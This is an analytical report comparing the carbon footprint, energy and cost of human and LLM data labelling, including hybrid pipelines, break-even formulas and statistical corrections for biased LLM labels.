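Ren and colleagues compared the energy a person and a language model use to write a 500-word page. They assumed that people write 300 words an hour, so a page takes 1.67 hours. The average American uses 4,437 kWh of electricity a year at home, which comes to 0.85 kWh over 1.67 hours. They estimated that the graphics chips running Llama-3-70B, a medium-sized open model from Meta, use 0.010 kWh per page. Including the rest of the server raises this to 0.017 kWh, and adding the data centre's overhead raises it to 0.020 kWh.

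| One 500-word page | US resident | LLM | Human-to-LLM ratio, US | Human-to-LLM ratio, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.85 kWh | 0.020 kWh | 44 | 3.4 |
| Carbon dioxide | 800 g | 15 g | 53 | 13 |
| Water | 5.7 litres | 0.14 litres | 40 | 9.1 |
| Cost | $12.08 | $0.08 | 150 | 16 |

Llama is free to download, so the LLM cost is based on the most expensive OpenAI model at the time. With Gemma-2B-it, a much smaller model, the ratios rise to between 1,200 and 4,400 in the United States and between 130 and 1,100 in India.

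Several of these choices favour the person. Ren and colleagues doubled the model's emissions from 7.6 g to 15 g to account for manufacturing its hardware, but left out the writer's computer. They also left out emissions from training the model and educating the writer.

The energy and carbon figures cover different electricity use. The 0.85 kWh covers only electricity used at home, while the 800 g comes from 4.20 tonnes per person per year, which also includes electricity for factories, shops and offices. Home electricity alone would cause about 330 g, and the carbon ratio would be about 22 instead of 53. Counting all of an average American's emissions, 14.1 tonnes a year, would raise the figure to 2,700 g and the ratio to about 177.

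Tomlinson and colleagues, a team that included three of the same researchers, had used the whole footprint in an earlier study. They assigned 1,400 g to an American writing a 250-word page and 180 g to an Indian resident doing the same. They estimated 1.6 g per query for BLOOM and 2.2 g for ChatGPT, including 1.84 g for training, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month. They report that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page than a person. Dividing their per-page figures by their per-query figures gives only about 80 to 900, perhaps because one query can produce more than a page.

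### From pages to videos

A year has 8,760 hours, so 8,204 expert hours correspond to 94% of one person's annual emissions. The table compares the resulting emissions with GPT-4o's range of 328 to 698 kg.

| What counts for the experts | Emissions | Multiple of GPT-4o's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 50-watt laptop | 153 kg | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Share of an Indian resident's electricity-related emissions | 936 kg | 1.3 to 2.9 |
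| Office, commute and equipment | 3,590 kg | 5 to 11 |
| Share of a US resident's electricity-related emissions | 3,930 kg | 6 to 12 |
| Share of a US resident's whole footprint | 13,200 kg | 19 to 40 |

These are calculations from the annual and daily figures above, and no published study gives them for the YouTube job. The ranking also depends on the estimate for the model. If we use Jung and colleagues' figure of 1,473 kg for GPT-4o, experts in India would also have a smaller footprint than the model, at 936 kg.

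The ratio of human to model emissions is much smaller for labelling than for writing, so the ratios from the writing studies can't be applied to labelling. If GPT-4o's emissions are doubled to include hardware, as in the page comparison, the electricity-related share of the experts' emissions is only 3 to 6 times as large as the model's emissions, compared with 53 times for a page. The ratio is smaller because an expert spends only 3 minutes on a video, for which the model reads eight prompts of about 6,000 tokens each, whereas a person spends 100 minutes on a page that the model can write in fewer than 700 tokens.

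Morin and Marttinen Larsson cited the page comparison to argue that LLMs use far less energy and water and emit far less carbon than people doing equivalent work. Hartmann objects that the comparison used a mid-sized model without reasoning, and that the paper it came from warns that larger models may use more energy than people. The YouTube job supports this objection. If the model wrote thousands of reasoning tokens per label, it would emit about 1,920 kg by the highest estimate in the previous section. Doubling that to account for hardware gives 3,840 kg, almost the same as the experts' 3,930 kg.

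### Does an employer rent part of a person's life?

Ren and colleagues assign part of the footprint of an annotator's home life to the labelling job, which they admit "may seem unconventional". They argue that an employer is effectively renting part of a person's life, typically 40 hours a week. A salary pays for food and housing as well as the effort of typing, and they think environmental accounting should work the same way. Otherwise, companies could ignore much of the environmental impact of their workforce.

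One objection to the comparison with AI is that people still heat their homes, eat and travel when a model takes over their task. The comparison has also met resistance in industrial ecology, the field that studies such footprints. *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*, a post on the website of the International Society for Industrial Ecology (IS4IE), warns that the ratio of 130 to 1,500 can easily be used to downplay the environmental impact of language models.

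The two sides are answering different questions. Attribution divides existing emissions among activities. If a bus with 40 passengers emits 20 kg on a trip, each passenger's share is 0.5 kg. But if one passenger stays at home, the bus still runs and emits almost the full 20 kg. The passenger's share is therefore a reasonable way to assign responsibility for the emissions, but a poor estimate of how much would be saved if that person didn't travel.

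Suppose a medical school employs six researchers whether or not they label the YouTube videos. If GPT-4o does the labelling, they work on something else, with the same laptops and in the same offices. The school gets more research done, but the researchers' emissions don't fall, and GPT-4o adds 328 to 698 kg to the total.

If the school would otherwise hire new annotators, using the model could avoid some commuting and office space. The saving might then approach the 3,590 kg above, unless those people commute to another job instead. Either way, most of the 13,200 kg would remain, because it comes from people's lives outside the job. Whoever spends the money saved on wages will also cause emissions. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that the freed human time may cause new environmental harm.

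A researcher choosing between experts and a model needs to know how the choice would change emissions, which a comparison of whole footprints doesn't show. That comparison better describes how many resources a society devotes to a kind of work. Even then, dividing a year's emissions by all 8,760 hours in the year fits poorly with the argument about salaries. If the salary supports the person's entire life, the emissions should be divided by the hours worked. At 2,080 hours a year, the YouTube job's share would be 55,600 kg instead of 13,200 kg.

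A comparison of whole footprints should also include the people behind the model. Tomlinson and colleagues leave out the engineers who built the AI, and compare this to leaving out a writer's parents. The analogy is weak because customers pay for the engineers' work, unlike that of a writer's parents. The omission probably matters little here, though. If a fifth of the $21,800 API bill paid for staff at $100 an hour (invented figures), it would cover 44 hours of work, with a footprint of about 70 kg.

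Researchers' time can cause more emissions than the AI they use. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that an American who spends a minute writing a query and a few seconds waiting for the answer causes about 30 g of emissions, roughly 15 times as much as the AI. A labelling program sends its queries automatically, but people still have to build and check it. By the whole-footprint method, the 39 expert hours for the gold-standard set account for 63 kg, about as much as the hybrid pipeline's electricity.

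### Why a coding study found the opposite

In *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development*, Cheung, Kaul and colleagues (2025) found that programming with an LLM's help had, on average, 32.72 times the carbon footprint of programming by hand. They counted only a laptop drawing 4.075 watts for the person, and 11 Wh per query for the model, including 8.8 Wh for training.

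On these figures, one query uses as much electricity as 2.7 hours of work on the laptop, so a query that saves an hour of that work still uses more electricity than it saves. Each time the model's code failed and the programmer had to ask again, the new query used another 11 Wh.

Both inputs differ greatly from those in the writing studies. A 50-watt laptop would draw about 12 times as much power, and leaving out training would cut the energy per query by four fifths. With both changes, the queries would cause about half the emissions of manual programming, instead of roughly 33 times as much. The programmer's remaining laptop time would add to this, so the two methods might have similar footprints.

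For the YouTube job, the inputs of Cheung and colleagues would give 12.5 kg for the experts and 5,400 kg for GPT-4o. The model's footprint would then look about 430 times as large as the experts', whereas the whole-footprint method makes it look up to 40 times smaller. Both calculations use the same videos, working hours and number of calls.

Unlike the writing studies, the coding study counts failed attempts. Labelling usually needs few retries, but a project that tests many prompts on thousands of items should count those test calls.

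### When cheap labels lead to more labelling

When a task becomes cheaper, people tend to do more of it, which can cancel out some or all of the savings. Economists call this the rebound effect. Tomlinson et al. and Ren et al. both warn about it, and Ren et al. think it unlikely that LLMs will simply replace people.

The $349,000 that research assistants would cost for the YouTube job could instead pay for GPT-4o to label about 2.6 million videos, 16 times as many. Emissions per video would be much lower, but the total would be between 5,250 and 11,200 kg, compared with 3,590 kg from the assistants' offices and commutes.

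Much LLM labelling probably doesn't replace human work. Morin and Marttinen Larsson's 143,933 classifications would have taken between 1,400 and 2,900 hours at the speed of the people in Hartmann's pronoun study. The tasks differ, but few linguists could pay for anything like that much work. Without an LLM, Morin and Marttinen Larsson would have labelled a smaller sample.

The same is true of the YouTube videos, since Jung and colleagues considered manual labelling of the full dataset infeasible. Without a model, the project might have ended with the 310 videos in the gold-standard set, and the experts' laptops emitted less than 1 kg while they labelled those. The hybrid pipeline added labels for 164,085 videos and emitted about 64 kg more, roughly what the commuter's car above emits in 160 miles.

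## When does a hybrid pipeline pay for itself?

A hybrid pipeline pays for itself once it has saved more in LLM calls than it cost to set up. For the YouTube job with GPT-4o, that happens at about 2,300 videos, counting only computing and API fees. With a cheap current model such as Claude Haiku 5.5, the pipeline would save about $730 in LLM calls across all 164,085 videos. That would pay for about 17 hours of a research assistant's time, and building the pipeline could easily take longer.

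### Three designs

In a rules-first pipeline, a program labels items by looking for fixed wording, such as the standard entries in a hospital form, and an LLM labels only what the rules can't handle. Rules cost almost nothing to run, and anyone can read them to see why an item got its label. But a person has to write them and update them whenever the form changes, and they are little use for text that people write in their own words.

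Jung and colleagues' pipeline runs a small trained classifier first and passes its doubtful predictions to GPT-4o. This can be more accurate than using either model alone, because the two make different mistakes. When Chen and colleagues tested this design on sexually suggestive TikTok videos, the classifier had an F1 of 0.62, the slower LLM system 0.77, and the combination 0.81.

Some projects skip the second step. In *LlamBERT*, Csanády, Muzsai and colleagues (2024) had an LLM label 25,000 film reviews, then trained a small model on those labels to label the rest. The small model was almost as accurate as the LLM (94.8% against 95.4%). They estimated that it could label 7.8 million reviews in about 48 hours, compared with 367 days for the LLM on their hardware. By their timings, the approach saves machine time on datasets of more than about 27,000 reviews, roughly 2,000 more than the LLM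 has to label anyway.

When an LLM labels first, people review only the items it labels with low confidence, so human review is the expensive second step. TikTok uses this design for its simpler rules. Chen and colleagues tried many pairs of confidence limits to find the pair that let the model label the most videos while keeping overall quality at least as high as that of human annotators. For sexually suggestive content, the model could label at most 38.2% of the videos on its own. In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide items among a fast LLM, a slower reasoning model and human experts, and set the limits so that the error rate very probably stays below a chosen maximum. They report that this cut labelling costs by 78.5%.

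### The cost formula

The same formula covers all of these designs:

**total cost = fixed cost + labels × (cheap method's cost + deferral rate × LLM's cost)**

Both costs inside the brackets are per label. The cheap method's cost applies to every label because the method has to process each item before anyone knows whether to pass it on. When a person does the second step, the person's cost replaces the LLM's.

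Full LLM labelling costs the number of labels times the LLM's cost. Setting the two totals equal gives the break-even point:

**break-even number of labels = fixed cost / (LLM's cost × (1 − deferral rate) − cheap method's cost)**

The fixed cost here covers only what the hybrid pipeline needs beyond a prompt and a gold-standard set, since both methods need those.

If the denominator is zero or negative, the pipeline never pays for itself, however large the dataset. This could happen at TikTok with a commercial model, which Chen and colleagues estimate would cost at least a third as much per video as a human label but replace only 27% of the human work on sexually suggestive content. Running it on every video would raise the total cost by 7% to 24%, whereas TikTok's own cheaper model would save about 20%.

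Savings also vary between providers. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes pipelines in which a small model scored students' work and passed doubtful cases to a larger model from the same family. These pipelines cut costs by 49% with GPT models, 76% with Claude and 81% with Gemini.

### Break-even sizes for the YouTube pipeline

Training the classifiers took 216 hours on a rented GPU at $0.46 an hour, or $99. Each classifier label then costs less than a thousandth of a cent, compared with 1.66 cents for a GPT-4o label. Jung's pipeline sent 5.4% of its labels to GPT-4o, so it saved an average of about 1.57 cents per label. These savings covered the $99 training cost after about 6,300 labels, or 800 videos.

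That leaves out the training labels, which GPT-4o produced for 1,466 videos. At eight labels per video and 1.66 cents per label, they cost about $195. Jung and colleagues needed those labels anyway because they also analysed those videos, but another project might have to pay for them separately.

| What counts | Fixed cost | Saving per label | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, classifier training only | $99 | 1.57 cents | 800 videos |
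| Money, with GPT-4o's training labels | $294 | 1.57 cents | 2,300 videos |
| Electricity for training, at 1.42 Wh per GPT-4o call | 64.8 kWh | 1.34 Wh | 6,000 videos |
| Machine time for training | 216 hours | 3.17 seconds | 31,000 videos |

These figures are calculated from the published inputs. The electricity figure depends on the estimate of GPT-4o's energy use per call. At 0.67 Wh per call, the break-even point would be about 13,000 videos.

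The break-even point is much higher for machine time than for money because an hour of GPT-4o calls, made one after another, costs about $17.60, 38 times as much as an hour on the rented chip. A project with 10,000 videos would therefore save money with the hybrid pipeline but use more machine time.

Most of that time went into trying out settings. Training one version of the classifier per myth instead of 27 would put the break-even point in machine time at about 1,100 videos, although the classifier might be worse. Researchers can also train several versions at once on separate chips, so 216 hours of machine time need not delay the project by nine days.

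### When the LLM is cheap

These figures exclude the labour of writing the training program, comparing the versions and choosing the rules for passing labels on. If this work takes 40 hours (a guess) at a research assistant's full cost of $42.59 an hour, it adds about $1,700 to the fixed cost. The break-even point with GPT-4o then rises from 2,300 to about 16,000 videos.

The next table shows, for different LLMs, how much labour the savings would pay for. It assumes the same classifiers and deferral rate, and includes the training labels.

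| LLM | Full LLM labelling | Hybrid pipeline | Saving | Research assistant hours the saving would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $891 | $163 | $728 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | $21,800 | $1,480 | $20,300 | 477 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $71,300 | $4,590 | $66,700 | 1,570 |

With Haiku, the pipeline still cuts the bill by 82%, but 40 hours of work would cost more than twice what the pipeline saves. The project would need about 356,000 videos to break even. A hybrid pipeline is therefore worth building mainly when the cheap LLMs fail on the gold-standard set and the researcher needs an expensive one.

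Reusing the classifier also spreads the fixed cost over many more labels, for example when a health agency checks new videos every month. But this works only while the categories stay the same. TikTok often revises its labelling guidelines monthly, and a classifier trained on the old guidelines may then need new training data.

### Why the deferral rate was so low

On the full YouTube dataset, the classifiers passed on 70,777 of 1.3 million labels, or 5.4%. On the gold-standard set, they passed on an average of 43% of labels across the eight myths, ranging from 5% for the myth that kratom is a safe alternative to opioids to 67% for the myth that treatment should end in abstinence from all opioids.

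The rates differ because Jung and colleagues chose the gold-standard videos to contain myths, while YouTube's recommendations led further and further from opioids. The share of recommended videos that supported or opposed a myth fell from 21.3% at the first level to 1.6% at the fifth. A small classifier can easily recognise that a cooking video isn't about methadone.

A dataset of only videos about addiction treatment would have far fewer easy cases. The table applies the gold-standard rates to a dataset of the same size.

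| Deferral rate | Cost for 164,085 videos | Saving over full GPT-4o labelling | Break-even, money | Break-even, machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% (full dataset) | $1,480 | 93% | 2,300 videos | 31,000 videos |
| 43% (gold-standard average) | $9,670 | 56% | 3,900 videos | 51,000 videos |
| 67% (hardest myth) | $14,900 | 32% | 6,700 videos | 90,000 videos |

Even at a 67% deferral rate, the pipeline would save almost $7,000 on a dataset this large. The rate matters more for smaller projects. If Jung and colleagues had stopped at the first level of recommendations, they would have had 3,107 videos. Breaking even takes 2,300 videos at a 5.4% deferral rate and 3,900 at 43%, so the pipeline might have saved them nothing.

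A published deferral rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another dataset. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) reports rates of 7% and 16.8% for the same method on two sets of clinical texts. A researcher can estimate the rate by running the classifier on a few hundred items drawn at random from the full dataset. With 500 independent labels and a true rate of 5.4%, the estimate would usually be within two percentage points of the true rate. The gold-standard set is unsuitable for this if it was chosen to contain hard or rare cases.

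### Cheap first steps that need no training

A project can avoid most of the fixed cost by using a ready-made model for the first step. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" released in September 2026. Jev receives a question with a list of possible labels and returns a label, a probability for each option and a confidence score. It does not write text.

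Across 18 labelling tasks, Jev cost $0.027 per 1,000 items. On the 15 main tasks, the best LLM for each task typically cost 44 times as much, but Jev's macro F1 was typically 11.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's confident labels and sent the rest to an LLM. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the combination was about as accurate as Gemini alone (67.4% against 67.8% on the median task) at 56% of the cost. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it was slightly more accurate than Haiku alone (63.9% against 62.2%) at 27% of the cost. They tried six confidence thresholds on the same items, so a new project that picks its threshold in advance might do a little worse.

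The confidence scores failed badly on one task, judging empathy in conversations between people supporting each other. Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence score of at least 90%, but only 38% of those labels were correct. A pipeline with a 90% threshold would have accepted all of those labels and looked very cheap. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore recommend checking the scores against a small gold-standard set for each new task.

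Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, or about $334 for the YouTube job with Jung's long prompts. If Jev also passed on 5.4% of the labels to GPT-4o, the total would be about $1,510, almost the same as with the trained classifiers but without the 216 hours of training. Nobody has tested Jev on opioid myths, though, so the 5.4% is a guess. Jev would cost 38% as much per label as Haiku, so using Haiku as the second model would cost less than Haiku alone only if Jev passed on less than 62% of the labels.

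Lu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator*, had three small models from a public library vote on each text. When the models disagreed, an LLM decided, and the disputed texts were later used to train the small models. With GPT-4o as the LLM, this cut the cost of 1,000 labels from 24.7 to 6.4 cents and the time from 23 to 15 minutes. Across six LLMs, it saved an average of 72% of the cost and 56% of the time.

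These costs appear to include only API fees, since they match the token counts and prices. Renting the chip from Jung's study for those 15 minutes would add about 12 cents and reduce the saving with GPT-4o from 74% to 27%. With GPT-3.5, which costs less than 5 cents per 1,000 labels, the rental would make the hybrid pipeline about three times as expensive as the LLM alone. The small models need less than 5 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a researcher who already owns a suitable computer could avoid the rental fee and keep the full saving with GPT-4o, though that is only $18 per 100,000 texts.

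### Rules and radiologists in Heidelberg

*How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared manual, rule-based, LLM-only and hybrid labelling on the same 2,923 reports of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The reports came from 14 German hospitals and followed a template with 14 fields, such as the location of the clot and signs of strain on the heart.

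Fink and colleagues timed eight radiologists, five of them still in training, who shared the reports and filled in a form with the same 14 fields. The team also wrote a program that looked for the template's exact wording, and tested 18 open LLMs on a workstation and four versions of GPT-4. In the hybrid pipeline, an LLM handled only the fields where the text didn't fit the program's rules, usually because a doctor had edited the template's wording.

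The table gives means across the models. A report counts as accurate only if all its fields match the reference labels.

| Method | Accurate reports | Time | Cost | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 95.0% | 32.8 hours | €1,230 | not estimated |
| Rules only | 91.3% | under 1 second | not measured | not measured |
| LLM only | 85.1% | 12.4 hours | €2.60 | 1.4 kg |
| Rules first, then LLM | 98.5% | 1.8 hours | €0.40 | 0.2 kg |

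The radiologists' times are labour hours, and the other times are machine time. The emissions figures cover only the electricity that the 18 open models used while running. They exclude cooling, idle time and the manufacture of the workstation.

A few slow or expensive models pull up the means, so Fink and colleagues also compared each LLM with its own hybrid version and reported medians. Adding the rules reduced the median time from 6.7 hours to 1.0, the median cost from €1.19 to €0.17 and median emissions from 0.82 kg to 0.12 kg.

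All three medians fell by about 85%, as the cost formula predicts. In the companion study on accuracy, *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026), the rules failed on at least one field in 420 of the 2,923 reports, or 14.4%. Running the rules takes almost no time, money or electricity, so the hybrid pipeline needs about 14.4% of what the LLM uses of each. With free-text reports, the rules would fail far more often and the saving would shrink.

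The mean accuracy of 85.1% also understates how well a good LLM performs, because it includes a tiny model that got only 54.3% of reports right. GPT-4.1-mini reached 96.1% on its own, slightly above the radiologists, and would cost about €5.30 for all the reports. Someone choosing a method would compare the hybrid pipeline with a good LLM, not with the average of all 22.

### What the rules cost

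Fink and colleagues didn't count the work of writing, testing and maintaining the rules. They point out that this work is spread over all later uses, so it matters less as the number of reports grows. The number of reports needed to justify it depends on the alternative.

If the rules took 20 hours at €37.50 an hour, the average wage implied by the radiologists' figures, they would cost €750. The hybrid pipeline would recover this after about 1,800 reports if it replaced radiologists, who cost 42 cents per report. If it replaced LLM-only labelling, it would need about 2.2 million reports, because the median saving was only €1.01 for all 2,923 reports. The hospitals took three and a half years to produce the reports in the study, and at that rate they would need more than 2,000 years to produce 2.2 million.

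The emissions saving is also small in absolute terms. The median reduction of 0.70 kg is what the commuter's car from the previous section emits in less than two miles. Accuracy is therefore the strongest reason to use the rules here, if the measured advantage is real.

### A reference standard built from the rules

The accuracy figures may favour the hybrid pipeline because Fink and colleagues based their reference labels on the ones the rules had produced. Two senior radiologists reviewed only the 769 fields that the rules had flagged as invalid, and the remaining labels were left unchanged.

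In the 98% of fields that the rules accepted, the hybrid pipeline couldn't be marked wrong, because it copied the rules' label and the reference label contained any mistake the rules had made. If the rules recorded a clot on the wrong side and didn't flag the field, a radiologist who read the report correctly would be marked wrong.

Fink and colleagues looked for such mistakes in the companion study by comparing 400 randomly chosen accepted fields with labels that the radiologists had entered independently. The two matched in 399 fields, and the radiologist was wrong in the other. Since none of the 400 accepted fields was wrong, the true error rate is probably below 0.75%.

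This is good evidence that the bias is small, but it doesn't rule out one that matters. If 0.75% of fields were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, about 10% of reports would contain at least one, because each report has 14 fields. That would be more than enough to erase the hybrid pipeline's lead of 3.5 percentage points over the radiologists. The check also covered only reports in which the rules had accepted every field, and it would miss any mistake made by both the rules and the radiologist. A stronger test would have radiologists label a few hundred complete reports without using the rules' output, and resolve their disagreements.

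### Set-up and checking

Human work can cost far more than the software, even when an LLM produces all the labels. In *Cost-Effectiveness of a Large Language Model for Indexing Biomedical Abstracts*, Edema, Martin and colleagues (2024) sorted 500 abstracts on anti-ageing treatments by disease area and, in a harder task, by which "hallmarks of ageing" (a set of biological processes) they dealt with.

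| | Disease area | Hallmarks of ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual labelling | £2,197 | £7,598 |
| Expert who wrote the prompt | £840 | £1,120 |
| Researchers who checked the labels | £1,312.50 | £2,210 |
| Software | £18.85 | £18.85 |
| Total with the LLM | £2,171.35 | £3,348.85 |

On the simpler task, the LLM saved £25.65, or about 1%. Software made up less than 1% of the total cost, so a free model would hardly have changed the result. On the harder task, the LLM saved 56%, because manual labelling took 55.8 hours, up from 16.9 on the simpler task, while writing the prompt cost only a third more.

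The study dates from 2024, and current models may need less work on the prompt. The saving also depends on the hourly rates. Edema and colleagues valued the prompt expert's time at £280 an hour and the researchers' at £130 to £150. If a researcher on £130 an hour had written the prompt in the same three hours, the saving on the simpler task would have been about 22%.

Labelling more abstracts with an LLM costs little only if people don't check every label. Edema and colleagues suggest that LLMs pay off more with larger datasets because each additional abstract costs little, but on the simpler task, checking cost £2.63 per abstract, compared with £4.39 for manual labelling. At those rates, the LLM breaks even at about 485 abstracts, just below the 500 in the study, and the saving could never exceed about 39%, however large the dataset. If people checked only a fixed number of labels, each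 additional abstract would cost about 4 pence.

Checking an LLM's labels may be no faster than labelling from scratch. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites a study in which people who saw an LLM's suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster, and tended to accept the suggestions. In the abstract study, the LLM would have made the simpler task 39% more expensive if checking had taken as long as manual labelling.

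For the YouTube job, a person would need 2,735 hours to check every video for one minute each. At a research assistant's full cost, that is about $116,000, more than five times the GPT-4o bill. Checking a random 1% of the videos for three minutes each would take 82 hours and cost about $3,500. Adding that $3,500 to the cost of both automatic methods reduces the hybrid pipeline's saving from 93% to 80% with GPT-4o, and from 82% to 17% with Haiku.

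## How do labelling errors change the cost comparison?

With Claude Haiku, one label for the YouTube videos costs about 0.068 cents. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, each correct label costs about 0.075 cents, which hardly affects the comparison with experts. But this would be the full cost only if the researcher could throw the wrong labels away, and nobody knows which ones they are. The harm they do depends on where the errors fall and what the labels are for.

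### A rare category

Suppose that 2% of the 164,085 videos promote a certain myth, and that an LLM finds 90% of those videos and wrongly flags 3% of the others (these percentages are invented). It flags 2,954 videos correctly and 4,824 wrongly, so 4.7% of the videos appear to promote the myth. That is more than twice the true share, even though 96.9% of the labels are correct. The errors don't cancel out because there are 49 times as many videos that don't promote the myth as videos that do.

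Having a research assistant check all 7,778 flagged videos, at 3 minutes each and $42.59 an hour, would cost about $16,600. That is nearly 19 times the cost of labelling the whole dataset with Haiku, and the check would still miss 328 videos that promote the myth. A model that wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the videos that don't promote the myth would cut the cost of checking by about $9,600, so it could be worth a much higher API price.

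### Errors that favour one group

Errors do less harm when they are spread evenly. If 30% of one group's comments and 20% of another's are hostile, and a model mislabels a random 5% of all comments, the measured shares become 32% and 23%. The difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 9.

Now suppose that both groups are the same size and 25% of each group's comments are hostile. The model makes mistakes only in the first group, where it wrongly flags 10% of that group's comments as hostile. Its labels give rates of 35% and 25%. Its accuracy is again 95%, but its errors create a false difference of 10 percentage points, and labelling more comments would only make that difference look more certain.

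Hakimi and colleagues had crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 label the same 5,000 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. By the human labels, 24.3% of comments under the conservative CDU/CSU's videos were hostile, compared with 19.2% under the Greens' videos. By GPT-5.2's labels, the shares were 31.7% and 15.7%, which widened the gap from 5 percentage points to 16. Only 229 of the comments were under the Greens' videos, so both gaps are imprecise.

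### Correcting the total with a random sample

A researcher can correct a biased total without finding every wrong label. Experts label a random sample, and the researcher measures how far the LLM's labels are off on those items. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference:

**corrected share = LLM's share in the whole dataset + (experts' share in the sample − LLM's share in the sample)**

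Suppose experts label 1,000 random videos and find 20 that promote the myth, while the LLM flags 47 of the same 1,000. The LLM's share is 2.7 percentage points too high in the sample. Subtracting this from its 4.74% share for the whole dataset gives a corrected share of about 2%.

The sample has to be random, which rules out Jung's hand-picked gold-standard set. It should also be separate from the items used to develop the prompt, or the LLM may look better than it is.

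Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of this estimate as

**variance of LLM labels / N + variance of (expert label − LLM label) / n**

where n is the number of expert labels and N the number of other items with LLM labels. When N is very large, the first part almost disappears. In the example, the margin of error is then about 1.1 points either way. The 1,000 expert labels alone would have given 0.9 points, so this simple correction removes the bias but wastes some of the experts' work.

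The remedy is to give the LLM labels less weight:

**corrected share = experts' share in the sample + λ × (LLM's share in the whole dataset − LLM's share in the sample)**

Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and setting λ = 0 uses only the expert labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the LLM is biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the expert labels alone. Here the best λ is about 0.38, which reduces the margin to 0.7 points.

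### How many expert labels does the LLM replace?

Chen, Guo and Li offer a rule of thumb for large datasets: LLM labels reduce the number of expert labels needed by a share of R², the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. For a yes-or-no category, their formulas give

**R² = p × (s − q)² / ((1 − p) × q × (1 − q))**

where p is the true share of the category, q the share that the LLM flags, and s the share of true cases that it finds. The next table applies this to invented error rates.

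| True share | True cases found | Others wrongly flagged | Accuracy | R² | Expert labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 0.81 | 190 |
| 50% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.16 | 840 |
| 2% | 90% | 3% | 96.9% | 0.33 | 670 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 99.6% | 0.81 | 190 |

Language model labels that are 95% accurate replace four fifths of the expert labels for a common category, but even at 97% accuracy they replace only a third for a rare one.

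The rule also leads to a price for an "effective" expert label, meaning the cost of the precision that one more expert label would bring:

**cost per effective expert label = (1 − R²) × (cost of an expert label + LLM bill / number of expert labels)**

At 3 minutes per video, a research assistant's judgement costs $2.13. The table is based on research assistants judging 1,000 videos. Its last column is for a project that sends GPT-4o only those 1,000 videos and 10,000 others, and the figures in that column are adjusted for the smaller N.

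| R² | Experts alone | With Haiku on all videos | With GPT-4o on all videos | With GPT-4o on 11,000 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | $2.13 | $0.57 | $4.55 | $0.95 |
| 0.33 | $2.13 | $2.03 | $16.10 | $2.52 |
| 0.16 | $2.13 | $2.54 | $20.10 | $3.07 |

If the only aim is to estimate a share, sending every video to GPT-4o is a waste of money even at high agreement, because the $21,800 it costs would pay for about 10,200 more expert judgements. Using Haiku saves a lot of money at high agreement but almost none at an R² of 0.33. The comparison changes if the researcher also needs to find the individual videos or compare thousands of channels, because a sample can't do either.

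Combining human and LLM labels has produced modest gains on real data. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, combined 300 to 500 human judgements with labels from GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 or an open model, on news sentences, online comments and protest reports. They estimated differences between groups, such as the difference in hate speech between platforms. A correction that learned from the human labels how to use the LLM's output gave estimates with errors 8% to 21% smaller than those from human labels alone. Since errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, 100 human labels used this way were as accurate as about 118 to 161 used alone.

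The unweighted correction did worse on the online comments. When it used only the LLM's final labels, the typical error was 5.7 to 6.3 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for human labels alone.

Wang and Li also found that correcting LLM labels can increase the error. On the protest reports, the raw labels from all three models came closer to the truth than the learned correction did. A small human sample adds random error, which can outweigh the bias it removes. But on the news sentences, the open model's raw labels were further off than the corrected ones, and researchers can't know whether the bias is small without human labels.

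Two refinements reduce the number of human labels needed. The first is to use each model's probability for every category instead of only its most likely category. Wang and Li found that this saved 6% to 12% of the human judgements on the news sentences at the budgets they highlight. The second is to choose which items people check. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) give items a higher chance of selection when the LLM's output leaves more doubt about the human label, then weight the answers to correct for the uneven selection. In a test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, they needed about 870 human labels to reach the same precision as the best competing method did with 1,100.

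Collecting more LLM labels for the same items is a poor substitute for collecting human labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors are correlated, so a large panel can give only as much information as a few independent models.

### Human and GPT-5.2 labels for TikTok comments

Labels for training a classifier don't need to add up to the right total, and many imperfect ones can be better than a few good ones. Hakimi and colleagues tested this on comments under videos from six German parties. They spent $6.14 using an LLM to pick out 25,974 comments about immigration. GPT-5.2 then labelled them all for $28. Crowdworkers' 3,800 training labels, excluding the gold-standard set, cost $316.

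The researchers trained four small language models on each set of labels, ten times each. The table gives the average macro F1.

| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | $4.10 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

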